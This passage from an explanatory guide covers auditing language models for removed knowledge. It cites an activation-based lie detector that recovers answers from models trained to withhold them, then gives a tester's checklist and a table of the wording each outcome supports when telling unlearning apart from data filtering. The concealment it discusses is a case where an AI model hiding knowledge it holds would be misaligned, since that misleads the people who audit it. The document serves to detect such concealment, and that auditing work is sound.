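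The other kind of evidence comes from internal activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a model's activations to identify which answer option it treats as correct. This method recovered the right answer 85% to 93% of the time in models trained to withhold it, but fell to the level for unknown questions after RMU or NPO. It can therefore detect concealment, but it can't distinguish an unlearned model from a filtered one, so finding no sign of knowledge doesn't prove filtering. Kaleem's internal probes had the same limit. They found no more trace of the facts in models unlearned with NPO or RMU than in models that were never taught them, although the unlearned models relearned the facts faster.

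### A checklist and the wording each result justifies

The order below puts the cheap checks first, and starts with those that could make the later ones meaningless.

1. Count refusals and blocked questions separately from wrong answers.
2. Fix the questions in advance, and label each by its class and its distance from the topic.
3. Draw the curve against several reference models, with the answer options rotated.
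4. Check for innocent causes: rare topics, recent facts, a small model, an unfamiliar format and answers that the model could infer.
5. List every method that could have produced the curve, with a starting probability for each.
6. Test rewordings, distant topics, shared documents and the coherence of written answers.
7. If the product gives probabilities, compare those of the correct answers with the level expected from a model that never learned them.
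8. If the weights are available, retrain the model on half of the missing facts and test the other half.

A tester should publish the list from step 5 with the result, since a reader can't judge "probably unlearning" without knowing what else the tester considered. The table gives the strongest wording each outcome would support.

| Outcome | Wording |
|---|---|
| The loss disappears after the checks in step 4 | "We found no evidence that anyone removed this topic." |
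| A loss remains near the topic, but its shape is unclear | "The model does worse on this topic than comparable models. We can't say why." |
| A sharp hole, with no other distinguishing feature | "The pattern fits unlearning, a precise filter or well-separated excision." |
| A gradual loss, with no other distinguishing feature | "The pattern fits filtering, several kinds of unlearning, or excision." |
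| Losses follow shared documents or blocklist terms, whatever the wording, and answers stay coherent | "The evidence favours filtering of the training data." |
| Rewordings restore many of the answers | "The model still holds some of this knowledge. The evidence favours suppression." |
| Answers become incoherent only near the topic | "The evidence favours unlearning. We don't know how much knowledge remains." |
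| The model quickly recovers facts that the retraining left out, and a filtered model of similar size does not | "The model very probably learned this topic before somebody suppressed it." |
| Some features favour filtering and others unlearning | "The developer may have combined methods or distilled the model from an unlearned one." |
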